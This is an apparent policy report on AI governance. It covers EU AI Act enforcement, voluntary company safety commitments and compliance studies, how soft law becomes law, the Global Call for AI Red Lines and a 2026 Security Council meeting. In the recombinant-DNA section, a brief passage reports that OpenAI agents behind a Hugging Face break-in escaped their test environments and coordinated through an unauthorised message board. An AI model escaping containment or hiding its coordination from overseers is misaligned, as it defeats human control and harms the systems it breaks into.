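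By mid-October the AI Office was looking into how OpenAI and Anthropic contain and test their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission had the companies' replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month. After four months of enforcement, the Commission had therefore asked both companies many questions but had not penalised either.

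Even so, if the Commission asked the questions under Article 91, it can fine a company for giving a misleading answer. The Paris Call gives no government the power to demand an answer from a company.

The case may depend on whether the Act covers what happened. Constantin reports that lawyers disagree, because the Act exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. If the agents ran on unreleased models, the companies could argue that the Act did not yet apply. The Commission could answer that Article 55 covers systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. Its July 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. Both readings are plausible, but the narrower one would leave a large gap, since developers may use their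 most capable models internally for months before release.

The Paris Call has no such gap, because its shutdown promise expressly includes internal use. Neither does SB 53, which requires large developers to explain how they manage the risks of using their own models internally and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. But law has the advantage that a court can settle what it means. In the EU dispute, if the Commission fines a company and the company appeals, the Court of Justice can decide what the exemption means, and every developer will have to follow its answer. Nobody has the authority to decide what "where appropriate" means in the Paris Call.

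### A voluntary code with legal consequences

The EU's Code of Practice combines soft law with binding rules. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have too. But the duties in Article 55 bind providers whether or not they sign, so signing only changes how they show compliance.

A signatory can rely on the Code as evidence of compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, so in practice it has to design its own system. The Commission must also take commitments in the Code into account when it sets a fine, which gives signatories some protection.

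Signing the Code does not make a company immune. Article 55 grants a formal presumption of conformity only to companies that follow a harmonised standard, and only for the duties that the standard covers. Breaking the Code does not automatically breach the Act either. If a signatory missed the five-day limit for reporting a cyberattack, it would have broken a voluntary commitment, and the Commission would still have to show that the delay was "undue". That should be easier when the company itself had accepted that five days was long enough.

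Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission turn a voluntary offer into an obligation even more directly. If a provider offers safety measures during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office about a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision and close the matter. The provider still proposes the measures, but the Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider does not carry them out.

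SB 53 applies the same idea to a company's own safety framework. A large developer writes the framework and must follow it, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. This makes self-written promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. The company can also revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. State law also has less secure backing than EU law. Pasqua notes that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to limit the states' authority over AI. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but the federal government can challenge one in court.

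### A treaty that asks little

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI shows that a binding text can still require little of its parties. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and its convention is the first international treaty on AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign it.

The negotiators exempted much of what worries people about frontier models. The treaty does not cover national defence. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state can choose "other appropriate measures" for companies instead of the treaty's own duties.

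The treaty's remaining obligations are often as loose as the Paris Call. They include the same qualifier: parties must adopt measures that "require, where appropriate, testing" of AI systems before their first use. Parties must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses they consider incompatible with human rights, but a state could meet that duty by assessing the need and finding none. The treaty does not require developers to report serious incidents to a regulator or to be able to shut a model down.

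Supervision is also light, and no international body can fine a state or inspect a model. The parties report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and they are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

It can be unclear whether an old treaty applies to AI. Pasqua gives the example of the International Labour Organization's 1981 convention on safety at work, which sets general duties that may or may not cover a workplace run by AI. The AI convention was at least written for AI, and it obliges its parties to make remedies available to people whose human rights an AI system has violated, which no signatory of the Paris Call has promised.

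But the convention must first enter into force, and it had not done so by March 2026, eighteen months after it opened for signature. Once enough states have ratified it, it will take just over three more months to enter into force.

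## Do signatories keep their promises?

AI companies keep their voluntary promises unevenly, most reliably those that also help them sell products. In the most comprehensive study of such promises, researchers found public evidence that companies had done about half of what they promised the White House. There is less evidence about governments, because they mostly report on themselves. In nearly every case, researchers can see what a signatory did but can't tell whether it would have done the same without signing.

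### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft, and to publish what their models can and cannot do. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these promises.

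Four researchers later checked independently in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. They used only what the companies had published, not leaks or press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole group settled the disagreements. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

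The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied just as widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
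| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping to solve society's greatest problems | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The 92% score for labelling overstates how well the companies did. Only eight of them make models that produce sound or images, and the other eight received full marks because they had nothing to label. Without the four labelling indicators, the overall average would fall to 47%.

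The researchers give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their table of scores, and either figure would be the lowest average. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list once among the companies with no points and once with full marks. A company may have good reason to say little about its security, since a detailed account of its defences would help a thief. The researchers accept this, but point out that at least one company met each indicator, so others could probably disclose more.

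The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the scores. That is only moderate agreement, because two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. Much of the difficulty came from the vague wording of the promises. The companies had committed to "protecting children", for example, without specifying how. Meta earned that point by working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% therefore measures how much evidence the companies published, and the share of promises they kept may be higher or lower.

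### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explains how it will keep risks below them. "In the extreme", a company that cannot keep risks below its thresholds must not develop or deploy the model. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

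The clearest promise in the text is to publish a framework, and anyone can check whether a company has done so. Sixteen companies signed originally and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR also keeps a list of all the signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve of the twenty (60%) have kept the promise, ten from the original sixteen and two from the four that joined later. The twelve don't include IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The remaining six, which include Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China, have published nothing of the kind.

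The frameworks are weak by the standards of older dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a low score does not mean a company broke its word. But a company that copied the best practice from each of its rivals would reach 54%, which suggests that companies could score much higher if they chose to.

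These scores also measure the text of each company's framework rather than its conduct, so a careful company would score badly if its framework was short, and a careless one might score well if its framework was well drafted. Most of the research team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

The results on risk limits matter more for the Seoul promise, in which signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without specifying what would count. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether a company had exceeded its own thresholds. The low scores do not prove that any company broke the promise, because the Seoul text lets companies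 base their thresholds on a model's capabilities instead.

Two companies weakened their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and replaced its example of double the 2020–2024 rate with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach, but they promised to publish their reasons, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Anthropic gave up a more important promise in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause whether or not its rivals did, but it followed the agreed procedure better than the other two by explaining its reasons at length.

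### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct more broadly. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

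The experts were grading safety, not whether the companies had kept their promises. They used their own standards and weights, and the institute does not publish their individual grades. The institute also campaigns, and in 2023 it organised the open letter calling for a six-month pause.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggested that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable alternative. The companies have a reasonable argument that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do, and the signatories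 knew they had rivals when they agreed to it in 2024.

Several companies appear in more than one of these assessments:

| Company | Evidence of keeping White House promises, end of 2024 | Score for Seoul framework | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
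| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | No framework | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic take the first two places in all three assessments. That agreement is some reason to trust the rankings, but companies that publish a lot have an advantage in each assessment, and a secretive company with excellent safety practices would do badly.

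### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 and advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Critics argued that Google had broken its promises to both the White House and the Seoul summit, as Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April. The documents then arrived in stages. Most of these dates come from TIME and from a campaign group's timeline, PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*:

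- **25 March:** Google released the model as "experimental", and within days it was available to all free users.
- **3 April:** A Google product director said that a model card would follow once the experimental stage was over.
- **16 April:** Google published a short model card with a brief section on safety tests and no mention of outside testers.
- **28 April:** Google added a 17-page document with specific results. It mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.
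- **29 August:** PauseAI's British branch released a letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of failing to honour its commitments.

Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate". It said it had tested the model before release, and it later named three outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had also shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, but only after release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April documentation "meager".

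The wording of the promises helps Google. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. They agreed to be publicly transparent but set no deadline for publishing a particular model's results. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google left this out of its first model card, which looks like a lapse, but the phrase does not clearly require a company to name its testers. The complaint about the British institute is weaker, because the signatories agreed to consider tests by their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are based, and Google is based in the United States.

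The White House commitments covered models more powerful than any already on the market. Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as such a model, but those commitments had no publication deadline either. PauseAI itself accuses Google of violating "the spirit" of one of the Seoul commitments, which is probably the fairest charge. People need safety results while they are deciding whether to rely on a model, even one labelled experimental, and hundreds of millions of them had access to this one for about a month before detailed results appeared.

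Other signatories have interpreted their promises just as loosely. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first model card. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to another article by Fortune (2025). xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. A company can avoid much of what it promised if it alone decides which of its models are at the frontier and when they count as released.

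### Soft law at large

Most soft law on AI gives researchers little to check. Brookings reported that only about 30% of the programmes in Arizona State University's database mention any enforcement or implementation mechanism. The standard for what counts as a mechanism is also low. *Soft law 2.0* explains that it can be staff training, a committee or an internal "champion" for the programme, as well as third-party verification.

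Organisations often write programmes for others to follow. In 82% of cases the aim was at least partly to influence other organisations, and it is hard to hold anyone to advice they never accepted. The researchers did not measure whether anyone complied, but they found that drafters seldom plan for compliance.

### Does a code change what people decide?

Companies act through their employees, so a declaration may work partly by influencing individual engineers. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a similar effect in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is a professional society whose code is meant to guide decisions about software.

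Researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code of ethics and gave them a short version to read. All participants then decided what to do in 11 situations, such as whether to write software that would cheat an emissions test. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any situation, for students or professionals.

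The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With about fifty professionals in each group, a code would have had to change the answers of roughly one person in four for the experiment to detect the effect reliably. In a situation about the duty to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who had read the code chose the first option, compared with 59% of the others, and even that gap was not statistically significant. The comparison group had also been told that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tested whether a specific code adds anything to a general appeal. Participants also only said what they would do.

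McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. In their own data, none of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen's emissions scandal said they would write the cheating software. Engineers may learn more from a disaster they have heard of than from a list of principles, or those students may simply have been more interested in ethics.

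### Governments

Governments mostly report their own progress under the OECD and UNESCO texts. The OECD keeps an online database of national AI policies, and governments supply much of the information in it. UNESCO's constitution requires members to report what they have done about its recommendations. Such reports can show that a government has an AI strategy, but they rarely show whether, for example, its welfare office explains automated decisions to the people they affect. UNESCO's readiness assessments examine a country's laws and institutions more closely, but neither organisation scores countries on compliance.

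Outsiders have measured compliance for much longer in the G7, although few of its promises concern AI. Each year the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects some of the commitments from the latest summit and gives every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. It then converts the average to a percentage:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

An average score of +0.5 converts to 75%, which is close to the long-run result. The percentage makes compliance look better than it is, because a government that only partly kept every promise would still score 50%.

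Compliance estimates also depend heavily on the method. In 1992 the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels examined the economic promises of summits from 1975 to 1989 and put compliance at about a third. They measured how far governments achieved the economic results they had aimed for, while the Toronto group mainly checks whether governments acted. A government can therefore receive credit in the group's next report for announcing an AI research fund, long before anyone knows whether the money did any good.

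### Why compliance is hard to attribute

Even a perfect compliance score would not show that a promise changed what signatories did, because nobody can observe what they would have done without the promise.

Some companies promise to do things they already do. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the Seoul summit. The Seoul promise can therefore explain at most nine of the twelve Seoul frameworks. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments reported their models' capabilities, but companies have to do that anyway to attract customers.

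When a promise is vague, researchers have to decide what would count as keeping it before they can look for an effect. Much of the relevant conduct is also private. A company may have cancelled a risky experiment because of its commitments and never told anyone, or it may have ignored an internal warning that outsiders never saw.

The White House study does not compare signatories with companies that did not sign, but the Safety Index allows a crude comparison. On the institute's scale, where a C is worth 2 points, the Seoul signatories Mistral and Z.ai scored 0.33 and 0.88. Neither has published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, scored 0.47 and 0.87. Four companies are too few to prove much, especially as three of them are Chinese and face Chinese regulation. Still, there is no sign in these scores that signing makes a difference by itself.

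Comparing signatories with non-signatories can also understate a declaration's effect. If a declaration makes a practice normal throughout the industry, companies that never signed may adopt it too. Signatories would then look no better than the rest, even though the declaration had worked.

### What goes with better compliance

Companies seem more likely to keep a promise that sets a specific task and a deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their Seoul frameworks in early February 2025, days before the Paris summit. The deadline very likely affected at least the timing. This is the best evidence in these studies that a promise changed what companies did, though it covers only the publication of documents. The companies' dated pledges under the White House Accord will provide another test from January 2027.

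Companies also scored better on promises whose results customers can see. In the White House study, every company reported capabilities and all but Apple reported inappropriate uses, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. However, the researchers scored only public evidence, so visible promises were bound to score higher.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up in 2023 to work on safety, also scored higher on the White House commitments. The six members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes guidance on safety practices, which may have helped. But its members were among the largest or most safety-minded developers, and they might have scored well without it.

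Early signatories also scored higher than late ones, with 69% for the July 2023 group and 45% for those that joined in September. This result largely repeats the one for forum members, since six of the seven early signatories belong to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, but Microsoft had hired away most of its staff after it signed, so its score is a poor test of whether signing early matters.

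The study of the White House commitments recommends that commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public checking. This advice is sensible, but it is based on difficulties in scoring the existing promises, not on a comparison of promises with and without these features. Independent verification remains almost untested because so few companies have accepted it.

The prospect of a law may also help companies keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Companies may take voluntary promises more seriously when they expect a regulator to read them, or they may only have been preparing to obey the law.

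## How do non-binding principles become law?

A non-binding principle becomes part of a binding rule, a process called hardening, only when someone with legal power takes it up. A legislator may copy its wording, a consumer agency may hold a company to its public statements, or a customer may write it into a contract. All three have happened. In most cases, the non-binding text changed what a law contained. Cases where such a text caused governments to legislate in the first place are much harder to find.

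### Copying a definition into a statute

The clearest case is the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, because its wording can be compared directly with the OECD's. In November 2023, the OECD adopted a definition in which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act a month later. Article 3 uses the same phrase, gives the same examples of outputs and also refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". The main difference is that the OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, while the EU includes them in the definition itself.

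The legislators deliberately borrowed from the OECD's definition of AI. They explain in the Act's preamble that the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, partly so that other countries will accept it. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had relied on a list of programming techniques in an annex, but the legislators dropped the list. The EU also influenced the OECD. The proposal already counted "content" among AI's outputs, two and a half years before the OECD added the word.

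A definition is probably the easiest part of a declaration to turn into law. Every statute on AI needs one, companies prefer the same definition in every jurisdiction, and a definition imposes no duty by itself.

Pasqua makes the larger claim that the Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights go back to the 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The legislators do refer to these guidelines in the preamble. However, the Commission had appointed the experts who wrote them as its advisers, and Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation only three months after they finished. Pasqua also traces the Council of Europe's convention to earlier soft law, including the reports of a preparatory committee. The Council had set up that committee to study whether a legal framework was feasible, so its reports were closer to the first stage of drafting a treaty than to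 independent principles that later became law.

### Turning company practice into a duty

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice now commit to writing one for the AI Office, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. California's legislators wrote in the bill that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so reporting had to become mandatory.

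This is good evidence that company practice influenced the law. A developer that already has a framework can hardly argue that writing one is impossible, and it may welcome a law that forces its rivals to write one too.

The evidence that Seoul mattered is weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023. SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53, reached California's legislature in February 2024, three months before the summit, and already required a written safety protocol. EU negotiators had agreed on the duties behind the Code by December 2023. But they required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it organised the Code, and Seoul was the obvious one, so the summit probably affected the details. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists the Seoul commitments and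 the EU's rules together as early limits on AI but offers no evidence that one led to the other.

Legislators who copy industry practice also tend to copy its weaknesses. For example, California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies had voluntarily promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul in 2024. Like those commitments, the law lets each developer set its own risk thresholds.

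### Liability for a false promise

Consumer-protection law can make a voluntary code enforceable without new legislation. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Google of telling users of Apple's Safari browser that its default settings would keep out Google's advertising cookies, and then placing the cookies anyway. Google had also said publicly it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code requires members to disclose how they collect data. The FTC treated this as a second false statement because Google had not followed the code. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting it had broken the law.

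The FTC could seek that much only because Google was already under an order, from its settlement over Buzz a year earlier, that barred it from misrepresenting its compliance with privacy programmes. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so an AI developer that lied about following the Seoul commitments might at first receive little more than an order to stop. The FTC would also have to show that the lie mattered to consumers, many of whom have never heard of the commitments. California closed part of this gap with SB 53, which prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks.

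Courts can sometimes enforce a principle against a company that never promised to follow it. Once an industry has firmly established a set of principles, Marchant writes for the Carnegie Council, courts can hold a company liable for damage that results from ignoring them, and insurers can refuse coverage. Courts can also require more than an industry's usual practice. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No statute required radios, and few tug owners supplied them. A court could similarly decide that a careful AI developer would have paid for independent evaluation. But someone would first have to be harmed, and then prove that the evaluation would have prevented the harm.

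### Contract terms

Developers and customers can also give a principle legal force by contract. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The contract restricted the use of Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to remove these restrictions.

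A contract term is enforceable as soon as both sides sign, so it can take effect much faster than a statute. But it binds only those two parties, and a customer that dislikes the term can look for another supplier. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their firms to keep to the same limits. If every leading developer had done so, the department could not have avoided the limits by switching to another of them.

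### Human rights, 1948 to 1966

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948, with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. The same day, it asked its Commission on Human Rights to continue work on a draft covenant that would bind states. That work took eighteen years. Western and Soviet-bloc governments disagreed about whether rights to work and education belonged in the same treaty as free speech and fair trials, and in 1952 the Assembly decided to write two treaties. Colonial powers resisted an article on self-determination. By the mid-1960s the newly independent states of Africa and Asia had enough votes to help complete the covenants, and the Assembly adopted both on 16 December 1966. They entered into force in 1976, after 35 states had ratified each.

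The Declaration gave the negotiators most of their content, and the Commission had instructions to keep going. The leaders who signed the Call for Control gave no one such instructions. AI also changes faster than the matters the covenants cover. Torture meant much the same in 1976 as in 1948, but a limit on frontier models that takes 28 years to enter into force would probably be useless by then. Governments also worry more about falling behind a rival when they restrict AI than when they guarantee fair trials.

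Even this success is incomplete, because the two countries where it would matter most for AI have each ratified only one of the covenants. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and China has ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, to form a committee and write guidelines. The NIH formed the committee that October. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The NIH issued guidelines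 based on this idea on 23 June 1976. AI researchers met at Asilomar for a similar purpose in 2017.

These guidelines were not a statute, but the NIH made compliance a condition of its grants, so a university laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding. Private companies could choose whether to follow them. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 to cover everyone, but none passed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding within its city limits that year.

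Several things made this easier than it would be for AI. The NIH funded much of the research, whereas frontier developers spend their investors' money and their own revenue. Only a few laboratories had the technique, and they had no products to sell, so they had little to lose by pausing. The biologists could also plausibly contain their experiments by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. AI developers have no containment method as dependable. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had escaped their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

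The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979, after further research made the experiments look less dangerous. It could do this quickly because the rules were conditions of its own grants. Governments considering an AI treaty may want a similarly quick way to revise it.

### Did the declaration cause the law?

A declaration that comes before a law has not necessarily caused it. One useful check is whether anybody was already working on the law:

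| Non-binding text | Later rule | When work on a binding rule began | What the text probably contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, December 1948 | Covenants, 1966 | 1947, when the Commission on Human Rights planned a declaration and a covenant together | Most of the content |
| Asilomar statement, February 1975 | NIH guidelines, 1976 | October 1974, at the biologists' request | The graded precautions |
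| EU ethics guidelines, April 2019 | AI Act, 2024 | July 2019, with von der Leyen's promise | Some of the duties |
| OECD definition, November 2023 | AI Act, 2024 | April 2021, with the Commission's proposal | The wording of one article |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | February 2024, with SB 1047 | More companies with frameworks to standardise |

The recombinant DNA case offers the best evidence that an appeal produced a rule. The relevant appeal was the 1974 letter, written before the conference, in which biologists asked a specific agency to write guidelines. The agency did so within two years. The Universal Declaration and the covenants may both have resulted from the common plan of 1947. The Assembly might still have abandoned the covenants if the Declaration had failed, but nobody can test that.

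A law passed after a declaration of principles may have been proposed before it, as happened with the EU's ban on social scoring. The Red Lines organisers point out that UNESCO's members called for a ban in 2021 and that the EU's ban became law in 2024. But the European Commission had proposed the EU ban in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation.

A large count of policies that match a declaration doesn't show that the declaration influenced them. Pasqua reports that the OECD's observatory lists more than 900 national policies and initiatives, in over 80 countries, that are aligned with the OECD's AI principles, but governments could have written many of these without reading the principles. Better evidence would be a distinctive phrase that legislators copied, or a negotiating record showing that they used the declaration to settle an argument. Researchers would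 also need to study principles that never became law to learn how often the process fails.

### A live test: the Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a declaration whose outcome is still unknown. In September 2025, its backers asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The organisers are CeSIA, the group that later criticised the Paris Call, and The Future Society, another non-profit. They do not endorse a particular list, but their examples of what to ban include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and developing systems that nobody can immediately shut down.

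Since its launch, the Call has gained about 100 more prominent supporters, and the number of organisations supporting it has grown from about 50 to over 90. The supporters include 11 former heads of state and ministers, but no government. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, are among the individual signatories. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, although it has not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

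*AI governance through global red lines* describes two difficulties with making red lines enforceable. First, some are hard to define precisely. A regulator can define a ban on an AI system copying itself without permission fairly clearly, but a ban on "power-seeking" is much harder to define, because it is unclear whether an agent that acquires extra computing power to finish a harmless task would break it. Second, compliance is hard to prove. The article argues that developers should have to demonstrate in advance that a system will stay within the lines, as operators of nuclear plants do, but acknowledges that developers of today's language models probably could not. Strictly interpreted, some red lines would therefore keep most current models off the market, which makes those red lines much harder for governments to accept.

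The organisers also proposed steps towards the deadline. States could endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could summarise a fuller set in July. By December, either the UN General Assembly could pass a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a ministerial statement launching talks on a treaty. Even if everything had gone to plan, states would have ended the year having agreed only to negotiate, with no enforcement in place.

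Within days of the launch, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. He repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The summit's declaration contains no red lines. The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened it with four priorities, which are subjects for discussion rather than prohibitions. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists them as safety, human rights, capacity and transparency.

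The campaign has made some progress outside these meetings. Its organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six areas of risk came up at each, including loss of control, offensive hacking and children's safety. This may be a sign of convergence, as they suggest, but people who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines are more likely than most to agree on them.

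### The Security Council, 23 September 2026

In September 2026, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to convene the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate that month mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

The Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for the licensing of frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to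 asking for a red line. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, with verification systems. The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited its parties from developing such weapons by any method since 1975, so a new agreement would add most if it placed duties on AI model developers.

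The governments disagreed more than the companies did. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports several of their positions. The French foreign minister wanted states to make common rules within the UN. Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls, and China's called for solidarity and equal weight for development and security. Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Council was holding a briefing, so its members did not have to vote on these positions.

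The United States did agree to something narrower that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's visit, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, in addition to the channel for AI incidents. A round of talks is due in November. Such talks could eventually produce a red line that both countries accept. Xi and President Biden set a precedent in 2024 when they reached an understanding that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

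### The appeal of 23 November

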